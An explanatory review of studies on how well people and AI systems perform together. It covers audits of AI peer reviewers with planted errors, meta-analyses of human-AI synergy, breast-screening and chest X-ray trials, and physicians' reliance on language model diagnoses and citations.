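A researcher who puts an error into a paper knows that it is there. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were subtle, such as a slightly altered decimal, and others were blatant. One abstract now described 140 dwarf galaxies where the paper analysed 14. Each paper had three altered copies with up to four errors apiece, and a clean copy to test for false alarms. Twelve AI reviewer systems then read them all, except that one read only the astrophysics papers. These are the shares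 of planted errors that some of them caught:

| AI reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on conference reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

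Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, one model caught about five times as many errors as another. The scrutiny a journal gets from "AI review" could therefore vary widely with the model it uses, and a report's fluency is little guide to how thorough the review was. Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to catch. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%.

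False alarms were fairly rare. On the clean astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of the problems each system reported were clearly false, except for two small models with higher rates. But reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable, and the judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The audit also shows how much a known answer helps judges agree. Three AI models decided whether each review had caught each planted error, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or more. One of the researchers judged 132 of the same cases, all from one paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 96.2% of them (kappa = 0.91). But when AI judges had to decide without an answer key whether a general complaint about a clean paper was justified, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.58. The lack of an answer key probably also explains some of the disagreement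 among Kim and colleagues' scientists.

No human reviewers took part in the audit, so it doesn't show whether people would have caught more. They might well have missed many of the altered digits. One scientist in the study by Kim and colleagues was impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's code, and admitted that they don't regularly do this themselves because it takes too long. The planted errors also don't test the harder parts of a reviewer's job, such as judging whether a result is new or an experiment was worth doing.

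### What a mixed panel would gain

Kim and colleagues used their ratings to simulate different panels for the 53 papers that each had three human and three AI reviews. The table shows averages per paper, where "useful" means fully positive.

| Panel | Criticisms to read | Useful, including repeats | Useful and raised by only one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
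| 1 human, 2 AI | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 AI | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

When an AI reviewer replaces one human, the number of useful criticisms that only one reviewer raised stays the same, and authors have 17% less to read. Kim and colleagues recommend this mixed panel for venues that are short of reviewers. However, the last column leaves out useful criticisms that two reviewers both raised. When these are included, the mixed panel produces slightly fewer useful criticisms than the all-human panel. With three AI reviewers, the number that only one reviewer raised falls by more than half.

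A journal could instead keep its three human reviewers and add an AI. An AI review contained about four criticisms. A quarter of them were new and half of the new ones were useful, so the journal would gain roughly one new useful point for every two papers. The authors or the editor would still have to pick it out from the other criticisms. Leaving that job to another AI works poorly. A GPT-5.4 filter halved the reading for the panel with two humans and one AI, but it also cut the unique useful points from 3.9 to 2.2.

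The choice of AI reviewers also matters. The three in Kim and colleagues' study had the same instructions and tools, which may be one reason they repeated each other. In the planted-error audit, Skepthical retrieved cited papers, while the coding agent Claude Code wrote programs to check the numbers. In astrophysics, whether one caught a citation or numerical error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. Together they would have found about 60% of the citation errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical alone. A panel with two such systems could leave more of the routine checking to them, while its human members judged whether a complaint made sense by the standards of the field.

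## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled results only from studies that reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They searched papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and found 74 that qualified. These described 106 experiments on tasks such as diagnosing patients, forecasting demand and spotting deepfakes. Many experiments tested several kinds of AI advice or used several measures of success, which produced 370 comparisons.

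Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored time or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

g = (average together − average of the baseline) / standard deviation × small-sample correction

If people with AI average 75% on a test, the AI alone gets 80%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, then Hedges' g is about −0.5. The small-sample correction shrinks this by less than 2% for two groups of 25. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

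| People and AI together, compared with | Comparisons | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 370 | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creating content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
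| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

AI helped people considerably, but people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). That would be a loss of 2.3 points if scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The gain over people alone may be inflated, because small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

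For oversight, the most important comparison is between the AI alone and the AI with a person. The interval for this difference includes zero, so it is unclear whether adding a person improved performance on average. The average also combines opposite results, since adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.53) and greatly raised it when the AI was worse (g = 2.20).

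The average of −0.23 depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. The AI alone did better than the people alone in about two-thirds of the comparisons. If each had done better in half of them, the average would have been close to zero. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%.

*Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's press release for the study, describes combinations of people and AI as often better than either alone on many creative tasks. The evidence for this is thin, because although the combinations did significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions, their average gain on creative tasks could be zero. Most expert oversight consists of decisions, and on yes-or-no decisions the average gain was −0.53.

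### Fake reviews and woodpeckers

One of the pooled experiments shows how a person can make a better AI worse. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. There were about 25 people in each group, and each judged 30 reviews. Some of them also saw the verdict of a simulated AI, which Cabrera and colleagues described as 90% accurate although it was right on only 22 of the 30 reviews. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the accuracies were:

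- people alone: 55%
- AI alone: 73%
- people with AI: 69%

People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, but accepting every AI verdict would have given 73%. A person could reach 69% without any sense of when the AI was wrong, by replacing its verdict with their own in 22% of cases chosen at random (0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% ≈ 69%).

The 69% seems to come from a group that had help deciding when to trust the AI. On ten of the 30 reviews, a message told these participants how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type, which was 40% for very short reviews and 20% for reviews with more than three exclamation marks. On a yes-or-no question, reversing the verdict of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's verdict whenever the message appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 right,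 or 87%. The messages did not significantly improve accuracy on those ten reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can improve on it only by picking out the disagreements in which they are likely to be right and deferring to the AI in the rest. The AI's 18-point lead means that, in every 100 reviews, it is right in 18 more disagreements than the person is. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 48 reviews, with the AI right on 33 and the person on 15. A person who always insisted on their own view would bring accuracy down to 55%.

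A person who is more accurate than the AI is usually right when the two disagree, so they can trust their own judgment by default and defer only when unsure. In the same study, workers identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Choosing blindly between their own answers and the AI's could not have raised the workers' accuracy above 81%, so they must often have recognised which answer was right. The messages were also more useful in this task, because they named the two species that the AI tended to confuse. On two similar woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's answer without a message did worse than people with no AI, while those who also saw the message did not.

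Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Their meta-analysis did not test this, and the arithmetic of disagreements alone would produce part of the pattern.

Another approach is to take the choice away from the reviewer by dividing the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this. In one, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to be more reliable than a person and left the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. But in another, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8). Pooling judgments also removes this choice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which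 groups of several people and several AI systems made the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI made different mistakes. The study used written case descriptions, not real patients.

### Whether feedback teaches people when to trust the AI

People might learn when to defer if they found out which answers were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked how many of the 74 papers had given participants that chance. Two coders independently classified each of the 370 comparisons. Most participants attended a single session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on the correct answers. Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy (g against the better of the person alone and the AI alone) with and without feedback. Brackets give 95% credible intervals,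 the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

Berger and colleagues found weak evidence that feedback mattered across the studies as a whole, fairly strong evidence in studies with explanations, and none in studies without them. They argue that an explanation helps only if people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since an explanation can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

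However, none of the ten papers assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or more motivated participants. Only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, which would be the most direct sign of learning.

More than a third of the 98 comparisons with feedback also came from a single paper, in which Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed 65,840 answers from those experiments. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Participants with advice achieved 21–38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to follow the AI or their own judgment.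 Feedback may have taught them something about when to trust the AI, but not enough to catch its mistakes. Feedback over months on the job could have a larger effect, which these experiments did not test.

### Talking with the AI instead of receiving its advice

The strongest recent evidence for synergy comes from a study in which people could question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. Conversation with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points and conversation with Llama by an estimated 16, so people working with either model did better than people alone or that model alone.

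People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, so copying its answers cannot explain all of the improvement. They may have used the model to clarify a step or test an idea and then reached the answer themselves. These conversations are therefore a poor guide to ordinary review, in which the expert receives a finished answer and has to accept, change or reject it. The one-way advice in Bansal and colleagues' experiments is closer to ordinary review. Still, the improvement is a reason to let reviewers question the AI before they decide.

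The people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. In the group with the most reliable measurements, ability alone and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.64. People whose messages showed more attention to what information the model already had and what they needed to give it benefited more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. An organisation that chooses reviewers only by their expertise may therefore miss some of the best ones.

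### The 2026 update

*AutoAnalysis*, the newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI. Its October 2026 run pools 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 study. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). As in the 2024 study, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with an effect size of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks this loss to −0.20.

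The larger loss casts doubt on the improvement in the 2024 data, where the average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. It does not show that combinations have become worse, because the intervals for the two meta-analyses overlap. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

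*AutoAnalysis* did not require studies to test the AI alone, and only 54 of its roughly 450 experiments did. The rest measured only augmentation. As in 2024, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

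AI agents did nearly all the searching for papers and extracting of numbers. An agent from a different model family rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers per stage, a small sample for such a large collection. The two AI systems could also share mistakes, as panels of AI judges often do.

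### Newer AI, real experts and rare disasters

The 2024 experiments came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *AutoAnalysis* covers more recent studies, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind those now in use. More capable AI will outperform its reviewers on more tasks, and those are the tasks where combining people and AI has reduced performance most. Newer systems may also be better at indicating when they are unsure, which would help reviewers know when to step in.

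Many participants were crowdworkers or students who probably knew little about fake reviews or birds. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts. Expertise may still matter, because experts are more likely to outperform the AI at the task, and outperforming the AI was one of the strongest predictors of a gain.

Average performance can also hide the value of a reviewer who catches the most serious errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, five of them disastrous. A reviewer corrects three of the disasters and seven ordinary errors but introduces 20 new ordinary ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis. If a disaster does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, however, the total harm falls from 545 to 258 units. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise that people may be worth including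 for this reason, for example in radiology or bail decisions, and recommend measures that account for the harm done by each kind of error.

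## Radiologists and pathologists reading images with AI

Researchers have tested AI with crowdworkers and students, and also with specialists who read medical images for a living. One study of specialists took place during routine screening of more than 100,000 women. The AI systems in these medical studies classify images by giving a score, a probability, a mark on a suspicious area or the name of a diagnosis. A doctor who doubts the result can look at the image again but has no reasoning to check.

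### The Swedish screening trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace many of the second readings without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

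In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that reading workload fell by 44.2%, which means that roughly one mammogram in nine had a second reading.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Some grow after the screening, so not every interval cancer results from a reading mistake.

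| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers in the table that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall for further tests.

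The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning it tested whether the new method was better than the old one or acceptably close to it. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with two readers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with two readers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20. But the interval includes 1, meaning no difference, and allows for up to 18% more interval cancers with AI. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. At the same rates, a trial would need more than half a million women for a 12% reduction to be statistically significant.

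The journal's press release, which ecancer published, states that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant.

The rise in sensitivity was significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient, which is known as overdiagnosis. The European panel considers this unlikely to explain the increase, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

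### What the radiologists added to the AI

MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can safely take over most of the work of two, at least by the trial's 20% standard. It cannot show what the radiologists added to the AI, because radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. Measuring their contribution would require a third group in which the software alone decided which women to recall.

The radiologists clearly filtered the software's alarms. An interim analysis found that those in the AI group recalled only 2.2% of women, whereas recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant about 11%. However, the software could also have recalled only the 2.2% of women with the highest risk. Without knowing how many cancers that would have found, nobody can calculate a repair rate or a spoiling rate for the radiologists.

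AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 that AI alone had performed on a par with two radiologists in another Swedish study. But according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, mammograms that the software flagged went to a consensus conference, so radiologists could still dismiss its false alarms.

Radiologists may matter most for the cancers that the software scores low. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI scored 87.1% of the cancers found at screening at 10, but only 45.0% of interval cancers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have had only one reader. How often that reader would have caught them is unknown.

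### Why better-than-average AI brought no average gain

MASAI changed several things at once, including the number of readers. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of showing a radiologist an AI prediction. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each reading, they had the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

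Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. They averaged the probabilities the five gave and counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50%.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took 4% longer. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own judgments would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

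Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when the predicted probability of a finding was very low, and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the losses to two mistakes, which they describe with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

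log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own reading perfectly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading.

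Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI then gives a prediction that is eight times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent, based on details the radiologist overlooked. The odds should rise to 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

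Radiologists who give the AI too little weight lose much of its value, but this mistake alone cannot explain why some readings got worse. Adjusting an assessment too little in the right direction is still better than not adjusting it at all. The readings got worse because of the other mistake, counting information twice when the radiologist and the AI share it.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a probability of 30%. The AI also estimates 30%, based on the same shadow, so it adds no new information and the probability should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will raise the probability to 62%. With the low weight that radiologists actually gave the AI, the result is about 40%, which is closer to 30% but still worse than ignoring the AI.

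In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although the ideal combination would have lowered them. Double counting would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings the AI's predictions did increase the average error.

The finding of no average gain is solid, since it comes from random assignment and holds under several definitions of the correct answer. The explanation is more tentative because it depends on a statistical model that the researchers had not preregistered, and on the assumption that the radiologists' reported probabilities reflected what they saw in the X-ray.

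Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI. For one common finding, if missed diagnoses were treated as serious enough, the best division of work involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without the AI. But the AI dates from 2019, and the best division might be different with a newer system.

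### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Radiologists can also follow AI too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into the standard categories that guide the next step in a patient's care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. All ten suggestions in the practice round were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

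| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no group without AI, so it is unclear how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

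The error rate also limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers chose to make 30% of the suggestions wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep software that erred so often. With a more accurate system, radiologists would see far fewer wrong suggestions, though they might also catch a smaller share of them. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experienced radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

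The table's results for correct suggestions could matter more when the software is accurate. The very experienced radiologists departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions. If they did the same with software that was right 95% of the time, and still corrected 45.5% of its errors, they would be right about 80% of the time, far less often than the software alone. Some of these departures may have been harmless, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

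In another mammography study, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The reduced attention may explain the drop in sensitivity. Sánchez considers the evidence too limited to establish how large or lasting the harm from wrong AI advice is.

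### Eight pathologists and an AI that was rarely wrong

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial of pathologists using an AI that made few errors. Eight pathologists each diagnosed the same 658 cases from images of lung tissue, once with the AI's prediction and once without it, with a four-week break in between. This produced 5,264 pairs of readings.

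With the AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Pathologists corrected their unaided diagnosis in 477 pairs (9.1%) and replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one in 32 (0.6%). Less experienced pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. Agreement among the eight pathologists also rose, from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.76, presumably in part because they were following the same advice.

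These corrections are changes to diagnoses the same pathologists had made without AI, not corrections of AI errors. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those (22%) and gave the AI's wrong answer in 93. They had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93, so the AI seems to have misled them in only 12.

The trial's figures also imply that the AI alone was right about 97.7% of the time, six percentage points more than the pathologists who had its help. In roughly 350 readings (a spoiling rate of about 7%), the AI showed the right diagnosis and the pathologist still gave a wrong one. In nearly all of these readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Most of the accuracy lost to review therefore came from pathologists sticking with their own mistakes, and very little from the AI misleading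 them.

This is augmentation without synergy, but it does not justify removing the pathologists. The repair rate is based on only 15 difficult cases, each read by all eight pathologists. The trial took place at one hospital and covered four tasks on which the AI was especially strong. In a separate study of consecutive patients at the same hospital, the AI predicted lymph node spread in 95 of the 300 patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes.

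### What might account for the different results

The simplest explanation for the pathologists' gains is that the AI was more than 14 percentage points ahead of them, so they could improve a great deal by following it only some of the time. The chest X-ray AI was also better than most radiologists, and they could have gained a great deal by combining its predictions correctly with their own readings. But the two mistakes in combining the evidence lost much of that potential gain, and the harm from the AI's uncertain predictions cancelled out the rest.

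The form of the advice may also matter. A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to a spot they can examine for themselves and might otherwise have overlooked. A 40% probability of a chest finding gives them nothing new to examine, so they have to decide how much it should change their own estimate, which radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did poorly. MASAI cannot confirm this explanation because it introduced the marks and risk scores together.

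The studies also made different comparisons. MASAI compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, while the pathology trial compared each pathologist's work with and without AI. The mammography experiment compared how radiologists read when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong. Even if radiologists followed too many wrong suggestions, as in that experiment, a screening programme using AI could still find more cancers, provided that wrong suggestions were rare.

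Radiologists' behaviour in a short experiment may not last. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

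The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned to trust a reliable system, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Telling these apart would require knowing which of the rejected clots were real. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but many missed clots or unnecessary treatments would not cause a death.

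## Physicians using and approving AI diagnoses

The AI systems that read scans gave physicians only a score, a mark or a label. A language model can also explain its diagnosis and cite the guideline behind it, and physicians can check both. But a convincing explanation can lead them to accept a wrong answer.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it had used from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

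Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study's counts also show how the decisions divide according to who was right at the start:

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
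| All | | 736 | 608 |

When a physician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, no physician then found the right one. Reconsidering the question therefore seems to have helped little by itself, although seeing the AI's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought. In six decisions, physicians abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

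relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, both scores would be 100%. A physician who copied every AI answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who switched to the AI's answer at random would get scores totaling about 100%. These physicians' scores total 129%, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

The AI alone was still more accurate than the physicians with its help. The study's percentages imply that it was right on about 87.5% of the questions that three physicians each rated. These were only 192 of the 320 questions, but the decision counts give the same figure, with the AI right in 644 of 736. Physician review therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions in which the AI was wrong (a repair rate of 34%) and with a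 wrong answer in 67 of the 644 in which it was right (a spoiling rate of 10%). In 61 of those 67, they had kept their own wrong answer, as the lung pathologists usually did.

At these rates, review improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. If review corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, that accuracy would fall to about 86%.

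Whether physicians followed the AI depended heavily on what they thought of its citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had the right answer resisted a wrong AI answer 92% of the time when they saw no support for it, but only 35% of the time when a citation seemed to support it. Physicians saw support for the AI's answer in half of the 92 decisions in which it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

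Citations were still informative. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians had reason to doubt unsupported answers, but they doubted them too much. The study's figures imply that the AI was right in 122 of the 168 decisions without apparent support and the physicians in only 110, so the physicians would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers in those cases.

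The drop from 92% to 35% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 48 decisions. Its cause is less certain, because the researchers did not choose which answers got convincing citations. A physician who knows a topic well will probably notice when a passage fails to support a wrong answer, and will probably stick to the right one anyway. An unsure physician may read the same passage more generously and be more willing to switch to the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the effect of the citations from that of the physician's knowledge, in which right and wrong answers come with sound citations, merely relevant ones or none.

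### Useful suggestions that physicians left out

A physician writing a treatment plan can leave out something important, an error that multiple-choice tests don't capture because they always show the right answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) tests such plans with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect patients. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm, and these ratings served as ground truth.

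AI systems working alone gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of these cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which are hard to catch because a reviewer has to think of the missing item rather than spot a bad one in the plan.

In April 2026, the researchers ran a randomized study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

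- conventional resources, meaning internet search and medical reference works but no AI
- a chat with GPT-5.4, which had been the strongest model on the test
- any resource the physician liked, including commercial medical AI

Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The gain was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some physicians who were allowed to use AI did not. Those who did had a larger advantage, but they may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

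The physicians who chatted with GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. GPT-5.4 made many appropriate suggestions in these chats that the physicians left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues estimated that if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's own advice in those chats. The physicians did not achieve this synergy in practice.

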